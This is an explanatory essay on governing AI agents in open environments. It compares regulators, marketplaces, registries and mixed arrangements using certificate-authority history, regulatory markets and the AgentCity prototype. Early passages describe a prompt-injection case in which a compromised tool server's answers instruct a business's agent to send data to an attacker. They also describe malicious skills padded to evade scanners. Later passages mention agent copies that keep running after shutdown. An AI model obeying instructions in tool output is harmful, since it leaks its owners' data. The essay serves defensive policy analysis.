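A central arrangement might be a national authority that runs the registry and can give orders to every firm in the country. In a polycentric one, several registries, marketplaces and an owners' association might agree to share warnings and honour one another's suspensions.

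The authority's scanner would probably not notice the attack, because the instruction is in the server's answers, not in the files the registry holds. The firms are more likely to notice it. If each one has a 5 per cent chance per day of noticing the strange outgoing messages, independently of the others, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one notices on the first day. But that firm then has to tell the others, which companies are often reluctant to do. An authority could require firms to report within a day, while an association can only expel members that stay silent, and only if it finds out.

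Outside researchers could also do the monitoring. They found the malicious skills on ClawHub without any duty to look, since security companies gain customers by publishing such discoveries. This polycentric monitoring already works to some extent, but it depends on what researchers choose to investigate and on somebody acting on their warnings. In March, one security company disclosed a skill whose author had padded a file with 22 megabytes of filler so that scanners would skip it. People could still download the skill in mid-May. After Unit 42, another security company, reported it and four other skills, ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts.

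No single body in either arrangement can take all the steps needed to stop the attack. The registry can remove the tool from its list, which stops new users from finding it but does not disconnect agents that have already saved the server's address. The company that hosts the server can shut it down. Neither step affects the roaster's agent, which received the instruction in a message, or the address that receives the stolen data. ClawHub had the same problem. An attacker's server from the first wave was still delivering malicious software more than three months after researchers exposed it, because removing skills from the registry did not shut down the server.

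The authority could order every firm in its own country to suspend the agents involved, if it knows which firms they are, but firms abroad would keep theirs running. In the polycentric arrangement, each marketplace could suspend the affected agents that trade on it, wherever their owners are based. But a marketplace that halts trade faces complaints and perhaps lawsuits, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first.

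Recovering the losses may be difficult. The attacker is anonymous, and the volunteer was careless at most and probably has little money. The registry may argue that it lists tools for free and promises nothing. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, China's top court has taken the position that a provider of AI in the form of software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Official commentary adds that greater autonomy increases the care that developers and providers owe relative to users. But even the best scanners miss some attacks, so missing one is weak evidence of fault. The café chain might reasonably have trusted a popular tool. If nobody was at fault, the losses stay with whoever suffered them.

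Contracts would not help much either, because the roaster has no contract with the registry or the volunteer. A legislature could require registries to compensate victims regardless of fault, or require owners to carry insurance. An association could set up a fund for its own members, but not for a roaster that never joined. Central authority's advantage is clearest in this function, because a law can protect people who have not signed anything.

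Joint testing beforehand might have limited the damage. A laboratory could plant a harmless marked instruction in a tool and see how far it spreads among several firms' agents. Such a test would be possible under either arrangement, as long as firms were willing to bring their agents.

Afterwards, somebody should change the rules, for example by having publishers sign their releases with a secret key so that agents can reject updates from anyone else. By the end of May, ClawHub had proposed signing but had not yet introduced it. Signing would help if the attacker had the volunteer's password but not the key, and if agents also checked signatures on the tool's answers. It would not help against a malicious publisher, because a signature proves who released a tool, not whether the tool is safe. Owners could reduce the risk further by having their agents treat everything a tool returns as data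 and never as instructions, although language models do not reliably distinguish the two.

### Three jobs that nobody does

Reid and colleagues find three gaps in open environments that neither a single owner nor a single platform can close.

The first gap is the lack of a widely trusted issuer of identities. The technical standards exist, but companies have little reason to issue identities to agents they don't control, and an individual who runs an agent at home has no obvious place to get one. Let's Encrypt, a free service, fills a similar role for websites. ANS could become such an issuer, and its progress since Reid and colleagues published their findings in August has narrowed the gap somewhat. But an issuer must also be able to withdraw an identity, and without a central service that stays in contact with everyone who might check it, news of the withdrawal may not reach them. Decentralised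 systems therefore make identities expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months. Some agents may also have no owner to register them. Reid and colleagues consider the possibility that copies of an agent keep running after their owner believes they have been shut down.

There is also no way to halt agents across platforms. Stock exchanges and computer security response teams already use most of the necessary methods. But no standards body has brought platform operators together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that turned out to be a mistake.

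Nobody monitors the whole population of agents on the open web, because no intermediary connects all the participants as an operator does in a marketplace. Owners could pool their partial observations, but the methods are at an early stage, and nobody has settled who would run the pool. Without population-wide monitoring, collusion and mass switching may go undetected even if every agent has a verified name.

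The table compares what each body could do with what anybody does across open environments in late 2026.

| Function | Regulator | Platform | Registry | Polycentric arrangement | Does anyone do it across open environments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify agents and owners | Can oblige owners within its borders to register | Knows its own sellers | Knows its members as well as it checks them | Members can recognise one another's records | No, there is no widely trusted issuer |
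| Test them together | Can require tests before use | Can test agents in its own market | Mostly scans entries one at a time | Owners can share a laboratory | Only in early projects |
| Monitor the population | Can demand logs and reports, usually afterwards | Watches its own traffic as it happens | Sees listings and downloads, but little behaviour | Members can pool warnings | No, nobody has a view of the whole population |
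| Halt | Can order a halt within its borders | Can expel agents from its own market at once | Can remove a listing, but not copies in use | Each member can stop its own part | No, there is no halt across platforms |
| Assign responsibility | Can enforce laws that protect outsiders | Can enforce its terms on sellers | Can name a publisher whose identity it checked | Arbitrators can bind members | Courts do in part, where someone can find the owner and prove fault |
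| Change the rules | Can bind everyone within its borders, but slowly | Can change its own terms quickly | Can change its entry rules quickly | Members can adopt new rules at different speeds | Only through voluntary standards |

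## Mixed arrangements: a small centre with several overseers

Regulators, marketplaces and registries are good at different jobs, so combining them may make sense. A mixed arrangement centralises some assurance functions and leaves the others to several independent bodies. The American electricity grid works roughly like this. The arrangement is also compatible with polycentric theory, which presupposes some rules that all the centres share.

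### Which functions to centralise

Three questions help to decide what belongs in the centre:

1. Does everyone need the same answer?
2. Does somebody have to act before several bodies could agree?
3. Is a mistake reversible?

The need for a single answer or a quick decision is a reason to centralise. The centre can act first and hear objections later if its mistakes would be easy to correct. Otherwise, a second body should have to agree before it acts.

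| Function | Same answer for everyone? | Faster than bodies could agree? | Is a mistake reversible? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify: give out names | Yes, or one name could mean two agents | No | Mostly | One shared directory |
| Identify: check owners | No | No | Mostly | Many issuers |
| Test them together | No | No | Yes, another laboratory can repeat the test | Several laboratories |
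| Monitor the population | No, but records need one format | Sometimes | Yes, a monitor can withdraw a false alarm | Many monitors and one place to publish |
| Halt: pause agents for an hour | Yes, or they move elsewhere | Yes | Usually | One shared trigger |
| Halt: ban an agent for good | Yes | No | Barely, since its customers may be gone | Two bodies and an appeal |
| Assign responsibility | One per dispute | No | Usually, since the winner can repay the money | Courts and arbitrators |
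| Change the rules | For formats, but not for trading limits | Rarely | Less and less as owners build on them | A few common rules, and local ones for the rest |

Identification and halting each take two rows because their parts need different arrangements. Giving out names needs one directory, but many organisations can check who the owners are. A centre can be a trigger agreed in advance, like the one that stock exchanges share, rather than an organisation with staff.

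Sometimes the questions favour different responses. Suppose an agent seems to be emptying a company's bank account. Waiting for a second opinion could cost the company its money, but shutting the agent down by mistake could leave a hospital without supplies. The best response may be one that is easier to undo if it turns out to be wrong, such as delaying the payments and letting the agent do everything else.

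*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists reversibility among the criteria for deciding which AI systems need an independent check at all, along with the severity of the possible harm and how much the system does on its own.

The test cannot settle every dispute. A platform that wants the power to ban its rivals' agents will probably claim that every ban is urgent, so someone other than the platform should answer the test's questions.

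### How browsers decide which issuers to trust

The closest precedent is the certificate system that protects websites. When a browser opens a bank's website, it has to tell the bank's server from an impostor's. The server presents a certificate, a file that links the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority signed this file after checking that the applicant controlled the domain. The browser verifies the signature and checks that the server holds the matching key.

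Several dozen organisations issue certificates that the main browsers accept. Each browser relies on a list of trusted issuers, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the most important lists. Nobody appointed these four, but they have power over issuers because few customers would buy a certificate that sets off a warning in Chrome or Safari.

Issuers and browser makers write common rules in a body called the CA/Browser Forum. The rules cover, for example, how to check who controls a domain and how long a certificate may last. A new rule needs the support of two-thirds of the issuers that vote and more than half of the browser makers.

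Issuers also record their certificates in public logs, which several organisations run and nobody can secretly edit. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have rejected new certificates that lack proof of logging. Domain owners can check the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had produced a certificate for google.com without permission.

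In this mixed arrangement, many organisations check who controls a domain, and anybody can monitor them. The centre consists of common rules and a few lists, which mostly agree with one another.

### DigiNotar and Entrust

Any trusted issuer can vouch for almost any website, so an attacker needs to break into only one, and every additional issuer adds to the risk.

In the summer of 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer that had passed its audits, and created at least 531 false certificates. One, issued on 10 July, covered Google's websites. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion later that month and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and did not warn the public. In late August a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the issuers Google used. Investigators later found that about 300,000 internet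 addresses, the great majority in Iran, had received the false certificate, so somebody had probably been reading their users' email.

Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists within days, and it was bankrupt by the end of September. The removal also caused problems for people who had done nothing wrong, including the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for its own websites. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week so that officials could replace the certificates.

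This episode led to the public logs. An attacker today would have to either log a false certificate, where the victim could see it, or leave it unlogged, in which case the main browsers would reject it. This makes attacks much easier to detect but doesn't prevent them.

Entrust was an established issuer, and nobody showed that an attacker had obtained false certificates from it. But in 2024 it admitted that about 26,000 of its certificates broke a formatting rule, and it was slow to cancel them because replacing them would inconvenience its customers. In June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Certificates already issued would keep working until they expired. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in early 2025.

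Browser makers removed certificate authorities faster when the danger was greater. An attacker was using DigiNotar's certificates, so browser makers removed the company at once and accepted the disruption. Entrust was unreliable but posed no immediate threat, so they gave its customers months to switch to another authority.

Google had a conflict of interest in the second case because it also issues certificates. But capture is less likely because the evidence against Entrust appeared in public discussions, Mozilla and Apple reached the same conclusion, and Google gains little from taking over a customer, since it gives certificates away. A registry of agents could help people trust its suspensions by making the evidence public and having several overseers decide separately.

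### How free certificates spread

In the early 2010s most websites had no certificate. Certificates typically cost money every year and were tedious to install. The Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit backed by Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, opened Let's Encrypt to the public in December 2015. Let's Encrypt issues certificates for free. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, proves control of the domain by placing a code where Let's Encrypt can find it, and installs the certificate automatically.

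Let's Encrypt could start quickly because IdenTrust, an issuer that browsers already trusted, vouched for it. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40 per cent in late 2015 to about 80 per cent in early 2020. Let's Encrypt contributed to this rise by giving websites a free way to encrypt, and Google contributed by putting pressure on sites that didn't. Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014, and in 2018 Chrome started to label the others "not secure".

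A similar combination might work for AI agents, which still lack a widely trusted issuer of identities. If marketplaces turned away unidentified agents while registration remained slow and expensive, they would mostly exclude small owners. If registration were free but nobody checked for it, few owners would register.

A successful free issuer can make the system less diverse. By most counts, Let's Encrypt now issues more than half of all web certificates. A long failure at Let's Encrypt would affect far more websites than the loss of DigiNotar did.

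### What a certificate leaves open

An ordinary certificate shows that a server's operator controls a domain name, not that the operator is honest. By early 2021 the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, was finding that more than four-fifths of the phishing sites it examined used encrypted connections. Their certificates were valid because the criminals controlled the domains.

Many users misunderstood the padlock symbol in browsers. Google reported that only 11 per cent of participants in a 2021 study knew exactly what it meant, and Chrome replaced it in 2023. A "verified agent" badge could easily mislead people in the same way.

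Checking the owner's legal identity offers limited protection against impersonation, because companies in different states can share a name. Some issuers sell a more expensive certificate that names the company behind a website. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll founded a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the same name as a well-known payment company in another state, and obtained such a certificate for it without telling the issuer anything false. An agent registry that displayed company names would have the same problem unless it also showed a unique identifier, such as a company number, that other agents compared with their own records.

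The technical side of the certificate system carries over easily to agents, and the Agent Name Service already borrows its certificates and public logs. The browser makers' power is harder to copy because it comes from almost everyone reaching the web through a few browsers. Reid and colleagues describe open environments as having no central governing authority, and someone who builds an agent from open-source parts can leave out the certificate check. Payment networks and large marketplaces come closest to the browser's role, but only for the agents that need them.

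Browser makers also judge issuers on facts that are easy to establish, such as whether Google asked for a certificate for google.com. Whether an agent negotiated honestly, or whether several agents colluded on a price, is far more open to dispute. The precedent is therefore good evidence that a small centre can govern many issuers of names, but weak evidence that it could govern how agents behave.

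If browsers stop accepting an issuer's certificates, a website that used that issuer can get a certificate from another the same day and keep its domain name. Punishing an issuer therefore does less harm to the websites that relied on it. An agent should likewise be able to keep its name and its record of past behaviour when it changes issuers. Otherwise, overseers will hesitate to remove a bad issuer that has many honest customers.

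### The debate about a world body for AI

Before AI agents were common, researchers debated a similar choice in international AI policy. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared a single international organisation with a patchwork of smaller ones, mostly using the history of trade and environmental treaties.

They found that a single body has more political power and can settle contradictions. For example, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and it took decades to correct this. A single body also makes it easier to take part. Poorer countries and charities can't send experts to a dozen meetings at once, and neither can a café that wants a say in the rules for ordering agents.

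However, central bodies are slow to create. Nineteen countries took 8 months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The round of talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut. The extra time may have been well spent, because more countries meant more trade, but AI agents would change a great deal in seven and a half years.

A central body can also fail badly, because so much depends on it and lobbyists need to influence only one organisation. It also faces a choice between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway. If the largest members of an agent registry threatened to leave over a strict test, the registry would have to weaken the test or risk losing them.

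Cihon and colleagues thought two other considerations could favour either a central body or separate ones. Moving an issue to another forum can help powerful countries avoid strict rules, but it can also get round a deadlock, as happened with the treaty banning landmines. Separate bodies may contradict one another or gradually learn to work together. The many separate trade agreements eventually merged into the World Trade Organization, but this took decades.

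They concluded that the design of a central body matters more than whether one exists, and that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended watching whether the existing bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps before deciding. This is sensible, but they gave little guidance on when to stop watching. Six years later, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, still describe AI governance as a patchwork without a defined centre.

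The 2020 debate also concerned whole policy areas. Dividing the work by function avoids part of the dilemma, because a country or company might accept a common directory of names but refuse to let the same body judge its agents' behaviour.

### Licensed overseers that compete

In one mixed arrangement, the government sets the goals and private companies choose the methods. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) set out the idea, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) developed it further. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be subject to such oversight.

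The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome. Each carmaker must hire one of these regulators, but may choose which one and switch. The private regulators can set requirements, inspect data and impose fines. The government audits their results and can suspend or cancel their licences.

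The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience but not on safety, because the licence fixes the level of safety they must deliver. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce better oversight technology, which they doubt governments could develop themselves. They also think letting industry set the goals would be undemocratic, since questions such as what counts as discrimination are not purely technical.

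The model could also help with oversight across borders. In one example, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for fairness. Canada accepts all seven, Japan accepts numbers 1 to 6 and the United Arab Emirates accepts numbers 4 to 7. A company that hires regulator 4 can operate in all three countries, even though they never agreed on a shared law. An owner of agents could similarly use one overseer in several countries.

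Interaction failures, however, fit this model poorly. Suppose one private regulator oversees the café chain's agent and another oversees the roaster's. Each can show that its client followed the rules, even though the coffee didn't arrive. The government could count the failure against both regulators, which would give them a reason to agree on a date format. But when thousands of shoppers' agents switch energy retailer at once, each regulator's share of the blame may be too small to change its behaviour.

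### American laws on independent verification

Several American states have begun to build something similar. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an expert body that checks whether an AI system meets certain standards. The table shows the state measures that Kalkar and colleagues list as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April 2026 | Orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful |
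| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose findings can support a company in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Lets the state designate IVOs, but does not require anyone to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
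| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence for IVOs |

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January, according to a press release from the California State Senate. The FRONTIER AI Act, still a bill in Congress as of October, would require checks of the largest developers every six months.

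Illinois is the only state on this list that requires companies to undergo a check. A voluntary scheme has to give companies a reason to join. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that certified developers should not have to pay for harm that other people cause by misusing their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This would be a strong incentive, but it would take a legal claim away from victims, who never agreed to the scheme, and make a lenient certifier even more attractive to developers.

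These measures would do little about interaction failures. Those that specify what to evaluate refer to an AI model or an AI system, and the mandatory audits in Illinois concern catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to a particular version in a particular setting, and that evaluators should reassess after an update. This is reasonable, but it requires a lot of testing when agents interact. If 100 owners each update their agent once a month, retesting each agent with the other 99 would take 9,900 tests a month. Evaluators would have to test a sample of pairs, or test each agent with a few typical partners.

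### Would overseers compete to be lenient?

A company that chooses and pays its own overseer has a reason to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. Many securities full of risky mortgages received the highest grade. Overseers of AI agents could face the same pressure, and the honest ones might be the first to lose their clients and go out of business.

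Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and discuss the rating agencies, but reply that those agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors, whereas a private regulator that cheats could lose its licence. They argue that watching five or ten regulators is also easier than watching a thousand companies, and that each regulator has a reason to expose its competitors' cheating. They accept that none of this works if the government lacks the money or the will to act.

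The reply works only if failures are common enough for the government to compare the regulators' results. Suppose that clients of a strict regulator get 1 per cent of orders wrong and clients of a lenient one get 2 per cent wrong. After 10,000 orders each, the government would see about 100 errors in one group and 200 in the other, and could act. Now suppose that the strict regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster and the lenient regulator's clients have a 2 per cent chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lenient one has a 90 per cent chance. The government can't tell them apart by results, so for rare disasters it has to inspect their methods, which requires much of the expertise that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

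The threat to cancel a regulator's licence may also not be credible if that regulator serves most of the market. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easy for clients to switch. Browser makers could remove Entrust partly because its customers had many other issuers to choose from.

Kalkar and colleagues would instead take the choice away from the companies. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and its administrator would assign an evaluator to each of them. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help to govern the fund. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports this approach, since random assignment and central payment made the auditors there much more honest. (All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in money for evaluators, but that doesn't make the argument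 wrong.)

A common fund removes the competition for customers that was supposed to keep costs down and encourage new methods. It also creates another central body that somebody might capture. A fund still seems worthwhile for rare and severe failures, where leniency is hard to detect. Letting owners choose their overseer is less risky for problems like date formats and late deliveries, where customers notice bad work quickly.

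### AgentCity, a government for agents

AgentCity, a 2026 prototype, divides power inside an economy of AI agents. The agents make rules, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge disputes. The system runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, and the rules are programs stored on it.

Humans write the basic rules on who may take part and how voting works, and agents cannot change them. Within these rules, agents propose ways to divide a project into tasks, discuss the proposals and vote by ranking them. Software checks the winning proposal against the basic rules and turns it into a contract. Agents then bid for the tasks, and each task goes to the bidder with the best combined score for quality and price.

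Every agent has a human owner, who puts down a deposit. If an agent behaves suspiciously, software can freeze it at once, and a panel of at least five people then decides whether to release it or take some of the deposit. This division fits the three questions fairly well, because software handles the urgent, reversible step and leaves decisions that cost somebody money to people.

The designers planned to compare four versions of the economy, from one without rules to the full system. Each version would run ten times with 200 agents for 200 rounds. Halfway through, they would add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 of the most reputable agents and declare a finished piece of work faulty. They predicted that agents would complete at least 80 per cent of their project stages under the full system and less than 40 per cent without rules.

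AgentCity published these predictions before the results were in, which makes it harder to explain away a failure later. But the main experiments were still under way at the time, and the paper reports only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts. So far it is evidence that such a system can be built, but not that it works.

The planned experiments also wouldn't test what happens if an attacker controls one of the four special agents that register participants, manage debates, check proposals and write the contracts. This is the most important question about a small centre, but the designers assume that all four agents are trustworthy. Fixed rules stand in for the human judges, so the experiments can't show whether real people would be careful, consistent or fast enough. With the default settings, the common treasury would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so somebody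 would have to raise fees or reduce payments.

The designers may also have a commercial interest. They work for the foundation behind NetX, and NetX's *The Agent Enterprise Economy* says the project's own digital token is what makes trade between agents possible at machine speed.

Almeida and colleagues object to controlling algorithms with more algorithms, because each new layer leaves less room for human judgement. They want people to lead audits and to record what each agent is supposed to do. AgentCity's designers can answer that people write the basic rules and make the final decisions. But if software passes only a few cases on to the panel, its members will mostly see problems that someone anticipated and programmed the software to detect.

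### Keeping a small centre small

People who accept a small centre may still worry that it won't stay small. When something goes wrong, people will ask whichever body already works to do more, and open agent ecosystems have many gaps for it to fill. Hadfield and Clark expect this pressure after a disaster, when legislators may start to dictate methods they had left to private regulators.

Browser makers have already expanded their role. In 2019 the CA/Browser Forum voted on a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. The browser makers supported it, but about two-thirds of the issuers that voted opposed it, and it failed. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would reject longer-lived certificates anyway, and other browser makers followed. In 2025 the forum agreed to reduce the limit to 47 days by 2029, and no issuer voted against it. The issuers may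 have come to see the benefits, or concluded that voting against browser makers was pointless.

The shorter limit probably made the web safer, because a stolen key stops being useful sooner. A centre's growth is not always harmful. But the forum's voting rule was supposed to give the issuers a veto, and in practice it didn't.

Governments can limit browser makers' power by law. A European law from 2024 requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from issuers that member states have approved. Hundreds of security researchers warned that a draft might have prevented browser makers from removing a compromised issuer like DigiNotar. The final law lets browser makers take precautionary measures when they have well-founded concerns about a security breach. It still shifts some power from browser makers to governments, which may have their own reasons to protect an issuer.

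A written limit can work if the centre has good reasons to respect it. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the world's domain names. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru. ICANN refused within days, saying its role was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone. Its bylaws also forbid it to regulate what people publish online. It also had an interest in refusing, since a naming body that takes sides gives other countries a reason to set up a rival. A registry of agents could adopt a similar rule that lets it remove a name for a false identity but leaves bad behaviour for other bodies to judge.

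The arrangement is safer still if the centre lacks the means to exceed its remit. A directory could require cryptographic keys from two separate organisations before anyone can delete an entry. Neither organisation could then remove an agent alone, even if a government or a large member pressured it to. However, requiring both keys would also make it slower to remove a real impostor.

Cihon and colleagues mention regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. An expiry date can endanger a service that everybody uses, as happened when the contract for the catalogue of software flaws nearly ran out. The clause should therefore end only the extra power and leave the service running. For example, a registry's emergency power to suspend agents could lapse after 90 days unless both the owners and a consumer body voted to keep it, while the registry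 continued to identify each agent's owner.
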